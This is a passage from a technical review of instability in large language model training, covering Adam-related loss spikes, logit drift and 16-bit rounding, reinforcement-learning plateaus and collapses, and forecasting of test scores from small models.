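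When the steps are too long, the gradients grow, which should increase v and shorten the steps again, but v responds slowly. In one of Bai's runs, with β₂ at 0.99, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradients started to rise, but v kept falling until step 845. With β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5, v kept up with the gradients, and the run had only small oscillations.

A simple example shows how much β₂ matters. If a parameter's gradient has long been 1, then rises to 10 and stays there, the first step after the rise, without momentum, is 9.5 times its normal length with β₂ at 0.999 and 4.1 times with β₂ at 0.95. The step length takes 278 steps to fall to twice normal with β₂ at 0.999, but only 6 with β₂ at 0.95.

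Bai and colleagues then looked for the same process in larger networks. They trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Its loss spiked seven times, and each spike matched a period in which the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, stayed above the limit for three steps in a row. Calculating this indicator for one step requires data from the next, so it can detect a spike as it begins but gives little advance warning.

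Their largest test was a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. With β₂ at 0.999, its loss spiked several times. The team examined one spike in detail. Gradients in some layers had shrunk shortly before it, and the curvature along the gradient then exceeded the limit. Lower values of β₂ gave fewer spikes. In a smaller network, raising ε to 0.1 at the onset of a spike prevented it, because the effective learning rate cannot exceed η/ε.

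The mathematical proof covers only the one-parameter problem, so the case for language models depends on these experiments. The drop in spikes after changing β₂ is good causal evidence at 187 million parameters. It doesn't establish that slow averages cause most spikes in the largest runs, many of which already use a lower β₂. All six models in *K2-Horizon* trained with β₂ at 0.95, and the flagship still spiked often. The flagship run also used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit, in this case 1.0. Clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

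Bai's results may also explain why the gradient norm gave the K2 Team so little warning. The norm is a single number for the whole network, so it may not show a fall in the gradients of a few layers.

### Growing attention logits

Other instabilities begin inside the network. An attention head compares a query with a key by multiplying their matching entries, adding up the products and dividing the sum by a constant, which gives an attention logit. The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For two positions with logits of 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. If both logits become ten times larger, the first position's weight rises to 99.995%.

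Attention logits can grow quickly because each is based on the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling the size of both vectors quadruples the logit. Once one position has nearly all the attention weight, small changes in the logits barely affect the softmax output. Almost no gradient then flows back through the softmax, so training has difficulty correcting the head.

Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard length before comparing them, so attention logits don't grow just because the queries and keys do. In a head with 128 dimensions, two vectors whose entries have a root mean square of 1 can produce a logit of at most √128, or about 11.3, after the usual division by √128. Learned scale factors can raise that limit.

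Clipping scales down an attention head's query and key weights only when the head's largest logit exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 100 and the largest logit is 400, halving both sets of weights reduces that logit to 100.

Farid reports that Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this instability in small models in 2023, along with a similar one in the output layer, and studied how each depends on the learning rate. Raising the learning rate lets researchers study these failures without paying for a large run. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They applied query-key normalisation in every run to remove attention logits as a cause and study the output layer separately.

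### Drifting output logits and the z-loss

The output layer's logits for the next token also pass through a softmax. Adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the predicted probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't stop the logits from drifting up or down together.

The z-loss adds a penalty that does. If z_j is the logit of token j and p is the probability of the correct token, the full loss is

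$$L = -\ln p + 10^{-4}\,(\ln Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding 100 to every logit adds 100 to ln Z. If ln Z was zero before, this raises the penalty from 0 to 1 nat, while a drift of 10 raises it to only 0.01. The penalty therefore hardly affects normal training but strongly counteracts a large drift.

PaLM's developers introduced the z-loss, but their run still had spikes, so it doesn't prevent every kind of spike. Developers continue to use it at full scale. Chen and colleagues report that the open Marin project includes it in its latest recipe. The largest model planned under that recipe has 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Removing the z-loss made results substantially worse in Marin's smaller tests. Google's Gemma 2 limits the logits directly by replacing each logit z with c·tanh(z/c), which stays between −c and c. With c at 30, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6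 and a logit of 300 becomes 30.

### Late failures at 16-bit precision

Chen's team set out to explain why drifting logits do damage, given that a shift shared by all the logits does not change the probabilities. The drift comes from Adam. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The gradients on their logits are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero, as they always do under the ordinary loss. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave the average of the output layer's token vectors unchanged.

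Adam divides each gradient by a different number, which tends to be small for rare tokens. For example, gradients of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to zero, but dividing them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 gives −0.6, 1 and 2, which do not. The average of the parameters therefore moves a little, and such movements can accumulate over hundreds of thousands of steps.

In exact arithmetic, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but computers round. The bfloat16 format keeps only about two or three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as they grow. For example, logits of 3.2 and 2.7 give the first token 62% of the two tokens' combined probability. If 300 is added to both, they round to 304 and 302, because bfloat16 numbers of that size are 2 apart, and the first token's share rises to 88%. If 301 is added instead, both round to 304 and the tokens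 tie.

Chen and colleagues trained 404-million-parameter models at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Each model was trained on 96 billion tokens, or about 240 per parameter, which is 12 times the compute-optimal amount. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training. Then, in the run with the higher rate, the loss stopped improving and rose steadily without recovering. The researchers call this a "time-bomb" spike. It is especially wasteful because most of the compute has been used by the time anything looks wrong.

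The team varied the precision of the output layer alone to test whether rounding was the cause. They used 28-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens (about 570 per parameter) at a peak learning rate of 0.1, with five seeds.

| Precision of the output layer | Result |
|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | No failure during the run |
| 32-bit stored weights, 16-bit calculations | Failed late |
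| 16-bit weights, optimizer averages and calculations | Failed first |

The logits grew under all three settings, including the 32-bit one that never failed, so growth alone didn't cause the failures. The team also recalculated the logits in 32-bit precision from the same inputs and found that the difference between these and the 16-bit logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

The z-loss, μ-centering and a method Chen proposed each prevented the failures while keeping 16-bit calculations. μ-centering subtracts the average token vector from the output layer after every step. Chen's method trains the output layer with momentum SGD (plain gradient descent on a running average of gradients) and the rest of the network with AdamW. SGD doesn't rescale each parameter's gradient separately, so the drift never starts.

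The success of μ-centering is the most informative result, because in exact arithmetic the method would have no effect. These runs had no weight decay, so subtracting the average would leave every prediction and later gradient unchanged. Any benefit must come from smaller rounding errors.

Momentum SGD needs careful settings. It lacks Adam's advantage of taking relatively large steps for rare tokens, so Chen's team compensated by raising the momentum from the usual 0.9 to 0.99, which lets a steady gradient build up to 100 times its size instead of 10. The 404-million-parameter models then reached a final loss competitive with that of the other methods. AdamW also did much better with β₁ raised to 0.99 for the output layer, but every AdamW version failed at the highest learning rate, even with the z-loss or μ-centering, while the SGD version remained stable.

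A 32-bit output layer is the most direct fix, but it also uses the most resources. It slows one of the model's largest calculations and doubles the memory for the logits. Momentum SGD, by contrast, uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

The precision experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism in small models but weaker evidence about frontier runs, because Chen's team raised the learning rate to provoke failures and trained no model above 1.4 billion parameters. The learning rate in the precision tests was over 20 times the rate of about 0.0045 that the learning-rate rule in *K2-Horizon* would give if extended down to 28 million parameters. The team also chose small batches and no weight decay because early trials suggested that these settings make the failure happen sooner. They say the findings may not fully transfer to spikes that arise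 naturally in larger models.

The K2-Horizon runs provide a rough check. They used the middle setting in the table, with 32-bit stored weights and 16-bit calculations. The 3.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 5,800 tokens per parameter, ten times as many as in Chen's precision tests, and needed only one rollback. Long training at mixed precision can therefore succeed, at least with an ordinary learning rate and some weight decay.

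Chen and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study that traced delayed instability to 16-bit rounding elsewhere in the network, in the gradients of the attention layers. Rounding can also cause problems in reinforcement learning when the program that writes the answers and the one that scores them round differently.

### Bad data as a trigger

Engineers who skip the batch before a spike are treating the data as the cause. Chen's team tested this assumption on a different kind of spike, one that rises quickly and then recovers. They produced these spikes in 162-million-parameter models trained at high learning rates.

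A few tokens accounted for most of the rise in average loss. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100, they add 0.2 to the average. At the peak of one spike, a passage ended in "Command", and the correct next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The model gave the unrelated token "ible" a logit of 782, and its loss on the correct token was 610 nats. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7.

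Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the most extreme losses removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well. The researchers also tried skipping any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restoring the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, but more spikes soon followed.

A small change to the network, adding learned scale factors to the normalisation layers, worked better. The first models lacked these factors, and all five runs spiked. After the change, all five runs were smooth with the same seeds. The data hadn't changed, so something about the original network must have made it vulnerable to those batches.

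Evidence from large runs supports this. When PaLM's developers restarted from a different checkpoint and replayed the batches that had preceded a spike, the loss didn't spike. Rolling back further also got the K2-Horizon flagship past its repeated spikes. So a difficult batch can set off a spike, but only if the parameters and the optimizer are already in a fragile state. Skipping the batch can still help if the run leaves that state before the next difficult batch.

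### Which problems grow with scale

Training length is the factor with the best evidence. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, longer runs ended with larger output logits. Developers increasingly train models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal.

Lower precision is a plausible second factor. Some developers now do part of their training in 8-bit formats, which round far more coarsely than bfloat16. Chen's team left those formats for future work, so their results don't show how much sooner such runs would fail.

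It is less clear that depth makes training unstable, because the amplification of small disturbances doesn't always compound from layer to layer. If it compounded fully, a 5% amplification in each layer would become 23-fold over 64 layers. Farid measured how strongly each layer of two small Pythia models stretches a disturbance. Training greatly increased the stretching in individual layers but changed the stretching across the whole network far less, because consecutive layers increasingly stretched different directions. He used short passages of 16 tokens and measured only the forward pass, so the result casts doubt on the simple compounding argument but is only weak evidence about training stability itself.

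Widening a model also raises the largest value that normalisation can produce. RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. If one entry is much larger than all the others, its normalised value can reach the square root of the number of entries, which is about 90 for 8,192 entries. The K2 Team's Grouped RMSNorm splits the vector into groups and normalises each separately. In their 32-billion-parameter model, using four groups lowered the maximum from 72 to 36.

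The K2 Team say that using groups substantially improved stability, but their six full runs don't isolate the effect of grouping because the runs also differed in other ways. The flagship model had the most trouble and the 0.9-billion-parameter model had little, though neither used groups. The 7-billion-parameter model used four groups and still needed 43 rollbacks.

Sparse expert routing adds ways for training to fail, such as the experts that quietly stopped working in another developer's model, but it doesn't seem to require a much lower learning rate. The K2 Team tested six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts per layer, two of them active for each token, and found no steady trend in the best learning rate. The model with 128 experts did best at the same rate as a model with none, though the results were noisy. The full K2-Horizon runs don't show whether routing makes training less stable,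 because one of the two mixture-of-experts models needed few rollbacks and the other needed the most per token.

### Scaling the settings with the training budget

Because the safe learning rate changes with the model, developers try to predict it from small runs. In the K2 Team's tests on dense models, the best learning rate was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate. For mixture-of-experts models, the team counted only the parameters used for each token.

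Weight decay also has to change with the budget. At each step, AdamW shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate η times the weight-decay setting w. The influence of old updates therefore fades over about 1/(ηw) steps. *K2-Horizon* expresses this as a share of the whole run:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\,w\,T}$$

where T is the total number of steps. The team made this share smaller for models that train on more tokens per parameter, in proportion to one over the square root of that ratio. The table applies the formula to the four models that trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, all with w at 0.06 and T at 1.1 million.

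| Model | Parameters used per token | Peak learning rate | Steps over which old updates fade | Share of the run (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 0.0004 | 42,000 | 3.8% |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 0.0003 | 56,000 | 5.1% |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 0.00015 | 111,000 | 10.1% |
| 36B | 4.7 billion | 0.0004 | 42,000 | 3.8% |

The 36-billion-parameter model has the same settings as the 3.7-billion one because it uses a similar number of parameters for each token.

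The K2 Team then divided each model's loss by its own final level and plotted the result against progress through the run. The four curves nearly coincided. Dividing by the final loss only forces them to meet at the end, so their agreement earlier in the run is informative. This is consistent with earlier work by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that loss curves collapse onto one another when developers scale these settings together with the budget. The K2 Team's comparison doesn't include a full-size run with badly scaled settings, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to the scaling rules.

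A shared curve could help engineers notice a slow failure, because a large run that departs from the curve of smaller models may have a problem long before its loss begins to rise. But the plot leaves out discarded training, so the four runs can have similar curves without being equally stable. The 7-billion-parameter model follows the common curve despite its many rollbacks.

### Competing explanations for the largest runs

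Researchers disagree about how much of the instability comes from the shape of the loss surface and how much from the optimizer. One hypothesis is that the surface becomes more sharply curved as the loss falls, so a learning rate that was safe early in training becomes too high. Bai and colleagues object that training with Adam produces loss spikes even when the curvature is constant. Both mechanisms can operate in a large model. Bai's team say they probably interact, and that separating them remains an open problem. Farid also leaves open whether the spikes in large runs are catapults, other crossings of the curvature limit, or jumps from one valley to another.

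The late failures Chen reports don't fit well with some of the evidence from large runs. They build up slowly and the runs don't recover, whereas most of the flagship's spikes were brief. Rounding in the output layer could still contribute to the worst episodes.

It is unclear whether engineers should prevent every spike. In the two-parameter model, the spike moves the run to a flatter part of the valley, where the same learning rate is safe. Bai's team sorted the spikes in their transformers into neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic, but they don't yet have a precise way to tell these apart.

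Measuring the curvature during a frontier run would help settle the question, but Bai and colleagues describe the calculation as demanding for models much larger than 200 million parameters. A less demanding test would start from a checkpoint that repeatedly leads to the same spike, such as the flagship's checkpoint at step 199,500. Engineers could resume from it several times, changing only β₂ in one attempt, only the precision of the output layer in another and only the order of the data in a third. They would also need several unchanged attempts for comparison, because the spike didn't occur every time even from that checkpoint.

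## Reinforcement learning: late gains and collapses

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so a bad update can also worsen the training data for the next one. A model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

Developers now commonly follow pre-training and mid-training with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an influential early case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a pre-trained model without first showing it example solutions. In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program compared final answers with the known ones, or ran code against test cases. It also rewarded the model for using the required layout, but did not score the reasoning itself.

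The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The optimizer makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

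### Why a plateau can come before a jump

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 128 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% |
| 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% |

If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, about 60% of training steps with DeepSeek's 512 attempts would contain no successes. Larger groups are more likely to include a success, but they leave room for fewer questions. The K2 Team used between 8 and 128 attempts per question for different versions of its flagship, and *K2-Horizon* reports that the team discarded every group whose attempts all received the same reward.

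Each success makes later successes more likely, so learning speeds up as it goes. In a simple model, a single number, the log-odds of success, determines p. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update to that number is proportional to p(1 − p), and p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. In units of 1/η, going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 905, from 1% to 10% takes 95, and from 10% to 90% takes only 27. The success rate would look flat for about 97% of that time and then leap, although the learning rule never changed. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update from a single success in 16 about four times larger, which shortens the plateau, but successes remain just as rare at the start.

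*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model that learns from problems of increasing length. When each length is much harder than the last, reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. During the plateau, most rewards come from lucky guesses that reach the right answer despite mistakes, so the updates carry little useful information.

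The scoring rule matters more in reinforcement learning than in testing. Rescoring a finished model changes only how its results are plotted, but during training the score determines the model's updates, so pass-or-fail scoring can itself delay learning.

### Delayed breakthroughs

Training for longer doesn't help if the model never succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt in every group failed. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task that the starting model couldn't solve. None of them worked, including two that estimated the value of intermediate steps and ran about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded in a setting where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

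In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest delayed breakthrough. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, into a new programming notation, so the model could not have seen solutions in that form. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

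The team then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off while the rate of complete solutions was still below 1%. They switched back to pass-or-fail rewards from that checkpoint. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

Pass-or-fail training failed without the warm-up and worked after it, so the warm-up evidently made the difference. But the model may not have learned the skill from nothing. Failing 128 times on each of the 100 test problems would rule out an average success rate above about 0.02%, but not a rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, the team's 768 attempts per step would produce a success about once every 130 steps. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model reliable at something it previously did too rarely to be useful.

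The warm-up did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never found a complete solution. Practice on other puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they were closely related. Training on pattern matching led to success on the original family, which also required finding patterns, but training on number comparisons of about equal difficulty did not.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. It could then solve 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but almost none that involved a qualitatively different kind of motion.

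Other plateaus don't end in a jump. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), average accuracy over three runs rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in 150 steps, then reached only 25.4% after another 150. The share of groups with differing rewards fell from 44.0% at the start to 40.3% at the end, so the model was still receiving some training signal. Developers can't tell from a flat curve alone whether to keep training.

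### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its developers also saw the model suddenly start using the word "wait" more often when re-examining its work. They called this an "aha moment", a phrase the model had used in one solution, and took it as a sign that reinforcement learning had led the model to develop new ways of reasoning by itself.

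In the same run, accuracy and answer length also rose sharply at step 8,200 because the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at that step.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the pre-trained model from which DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In some of its answers to 500 maths questions, this model already wrote "wait" and "Aha" and went back over its work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with such passages were not necessarily more accurate.

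Liu and colleagues also questioned whether longer answers show better reasoning. GRPO divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 1,000-token answer. This favours long wrong answers over short ones.

Other work finds that models can reflect before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave partly trained models flawed reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could sometimes correct it. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pre-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model reflected without such prompting, but far less often than a version fine-tuned for reasoning.

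Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of openly released models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that almost never used the word, accuracy on 500 maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. Of 14 models that almost never used the word before fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, 13 began using it afterwards.

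In OLMo-3, a model with a fully open training history, the word "wait" appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pre-training stage and 4.03 times after mid-training, whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to a peak of 17.0. Another reinforcement-learning recipe applied to the same model didn't raise it, so the increase depends on the method.

One of Kou's runs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 16.9% to 76.0%, but much of that 59-point gain may have come from learning to answer in the required layout. Liu's team had tested the same model on these problems before any reinforcement learning, and it scored 0% with one prompt layout, 50.6% with another and 69.0% with only the question. The two teams used different test settings, which limits the comparison.

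Together, these results make it unlikely that reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero first arose during reinforcement learning. The sudden rise in "wait" fits the feedback described above, in which training amplifies a rare habit slowly at first and then quickly. The frequency of the word is also a poor measure of reasoning, since models can improve greatly without using it.

### Smooth curves for reinforcement-learning compute

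Average progress can be much more regular. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how success rates on held-out maths questions grow with training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 2, the model has made 10% of the gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid.

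The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. From three repeated runs, the team estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02. The ceiling also varied with the training recipe, and some recipes that led early fell behind with more compute.

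*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that this curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both explained over 99% of the variation on average, so a good fit to the curve doesn't prove that a ceiling is near. Extrapolations from both were reliable up to twice the compute in maths, but varied more in coding and planning. Forecasts in pre-training have extended much further, with Marin predicting the loss of a run that used 300 times the compute.

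As in pre-training, smooth averages and sudden breakthroughs can occur in the same run. Khatri and colleagues averaged results across 1,000 questions and left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits to make them more stable. Sun and colleagues point out that averages over mixed problems hide the few that a model can't yet solve, which are the most likely to show a plateau and then a jump.

### When every attempt looks the same

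Training that makes successful attempts more likely also tends to reduce the variety of attempts. The usual measure of variety is entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. In an entropy collapse, the model writes nearly the same attempt every time. The rewards within a group are then the same, so learning stops, and the model no longer produces alternatives that might work better.

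This happened to the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, when the K2 Team applied its maths training to a later mid-training checkpoint, and performance also fell. The team then alternated maths and coding over four stages, starting with maths. Maths scores improved again after the coding stage. *K2-Horizon* gives no entropy measurements or controlled comparison for this fix, so the reason it worked is unclear.

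A common precaution is to raise the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability, while leaving the limit on decreases unchanged. With a limit of 20%, the update stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to only 1.2%, so a higher limit gives rare tokens more room to grow. Khatri's team used this in its baseline recipe. The K2 Team instead added a small reward for entropy when training two of the five specialised versions of its flagship model.

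One of these two versions, trained for office work, improved without an obvious loss of variety. The share of tasks it solved in one attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement came from greater reliability, but the model also solved some tasks on which all 32 attempts had previously failed. The entropy reward's effect is unknown because no matching run was done without it.

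### Two programs, two probabilities

Developers usually generate attempts with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. The two programs' rounding errors differ, so they give the same text different probabilities even when the parameters are identical. If the second program's probability were 0.1% higher for every token, its probability for a 10,000-token attempt would be about 22,000 times higher. If each 0.1% difference were randomly up or down, the typical difference for the whole attempt would be only about 10%.

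To correct for this, the trainer multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability for that token to the generator's. A token with a probability of 0.3 in the trainer and 0.1 in the generator has a ratio of 3. The K2 Team capped this ratio at 2 so that no single token could dominate an update. The same correction handles attempts written by a slightly older version of the model, which are common when generation and training run at the same time. Large or frequent mismatches still make the updates unreliable.

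Reducing the mismatch can help a great deal. When Khatri and colleagues computed the output layer in 32-bit precision in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing this fix from their final recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because other parts of the recipe already made training less sensitive to the mismatch. The fix still helped the larger mixture-of-experts model.

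Mixture-of-experts models are more exposed because a tiny numerical difference can change which part of the network processes a token. Suppose the router scores two experts at 0.3001 and 0.2999 and uses the higher-scoring one. A rounding error larger than 0.0002 in either score can reverse the choice, and the token then passes through different parameters. In a network with 58 expert layers, a 0.1% chance of this in each layer would affect about 6% of tokens. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that switching experts further increases the differences in the final probabilities. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on the training software that the K2 Team used, warns that training can collapse completely as a result.

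*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording which experts each token used during generation and reusing them in training. The trainer still calculates how much weight to give each expert, so the router can keep learning. *Relax* (2026) tested this method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with two training systems. The mismatch in log-probabilities fell by about 38%, but rewards followed the same path with or without the method. These runs were already stable, so they can't show whether it prevents a collapse.

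The method also has a drawback. As training changes the router, it may select different experts from those it selected when the model wrote the attempt. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that reusing the old selections then gives a different gradient from the one the current model would produce. The paper proposes filtering the training data by how much the routing has changed, so that the trainer can use the router's current selections.

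## Predicting a large model's abilities from small ones

Marin forecast the final loss of its 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, but the model's test scores were much harder to forecast. The model solved 25.9% of the maths word problems in GSM8K. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the accuracy of the smaller models in the same series, called Delphi, and the curve's forecast was 12 percentage points too low. The largest of these smaller models used a tenth of the 25-billion-parameter model's compute.

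Forecasts of the loss can hold over much larger increases in compute. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 81 small Delphi runs, then used a pretrained network to correct the formula's predictions based on each run's settings. On seven larger runs, with up to 333 times the compute, the average error was 0.009 nats. The formula alone was off by 0.149 nats, so the choice of method matters even for the loss.

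### Why a flat curve can't locate a rise

Test scores are harder to extrapolate because their curves can bend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe such a bend as a structural break, where the formula for one part of the curve no longer holds for the next. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula in 2023 that allows for one:

$$Q = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

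Q is the score, C is the training compute, and d is the compute at which the break occurs. The constant f sets how gradual the break is, and c₁ sets how much the slope changes.

Well below the break, C/d is tiny and the bracket is almost exactly 1. With f at 0.25 and c₁ at −1, the whole last factor is 1.000025 at a tenth of the break's compute, 1.19 at the break, and 10 at ten times its compute. A researcher whose largest model has used a tenth of the break's compute would have to detect a 0.0025% change in the score. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 10% by about one percentage point. The researcher's data would therefore fit a break at ten times that model's compute, at a thousand times, or no break.

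Better curve fitting can't solve this, because the measurements don't contain the needed information. A forecaster has to find another signal that changes before the score does, or leave such tasks out.

### From compute straight to the score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early forecast of a test score. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI measured how often smaller models solved each problem, averaged the logarithms of these pass rates, and fitted a power law in training compute. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI extrapolated from models with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

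The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly close, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI could therefore predict how much more reliable a model would become at problems smaller models sometimes solved, but the forecasts did not cover the problems on which a new ability would have been most noticeable.

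Krajewski and colleagues applied a similar formula to twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, Q is the score rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. If Q is 20% at one compute budget and 40% at ten times that budget, the formula predicts 59% after the next tenfold increase and 74% after another. The formula has the same shape as the one Schaeffer's team derived for exact match, with compute in place of model size.

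The team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on one data mix, with 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over the twelve tests was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. Caballero's formula had an average error of 2.5 points but did better on six of the twelve tests, so there is only weak evidence that the simpler formula is better.

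The method's only early signal is the score. When fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed at chance on code and maths, so the formula had no trend to extrapolate on those tasks.

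### From compute to loss to score

Meta forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model (2024) on ARC-Challenge in two steps. Its engineers first used training compute to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted that probability into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Meta reported that the forecast was only slightly below the model's actual score.

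The probability of the right answer can improve while accuracy is still at chance, so it is useful as an early signal. But the second step requires some models that do better than chance, to show how probability relates to accuracy. Meta added its older Llama 2 models for this purpose. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that the Delphi developers also used outside models for this step, because their own small models all scored at chance.

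*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to follow one forecast through both steps. The researchers aimed to predict the MMLU accuracy of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 3.95 trillion tokens.

1. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Together these used 3.2% of the large model's compute.
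2. For each small model, they measured the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer's text divided by its length in bytes.
3. They fitted the task loss with the Chinchilla formula and put in the large model's size and data. The predicted task loss was off by 1.3%.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models. Given the large model's true task loss, this curve missed its accuracy by 0.3%.
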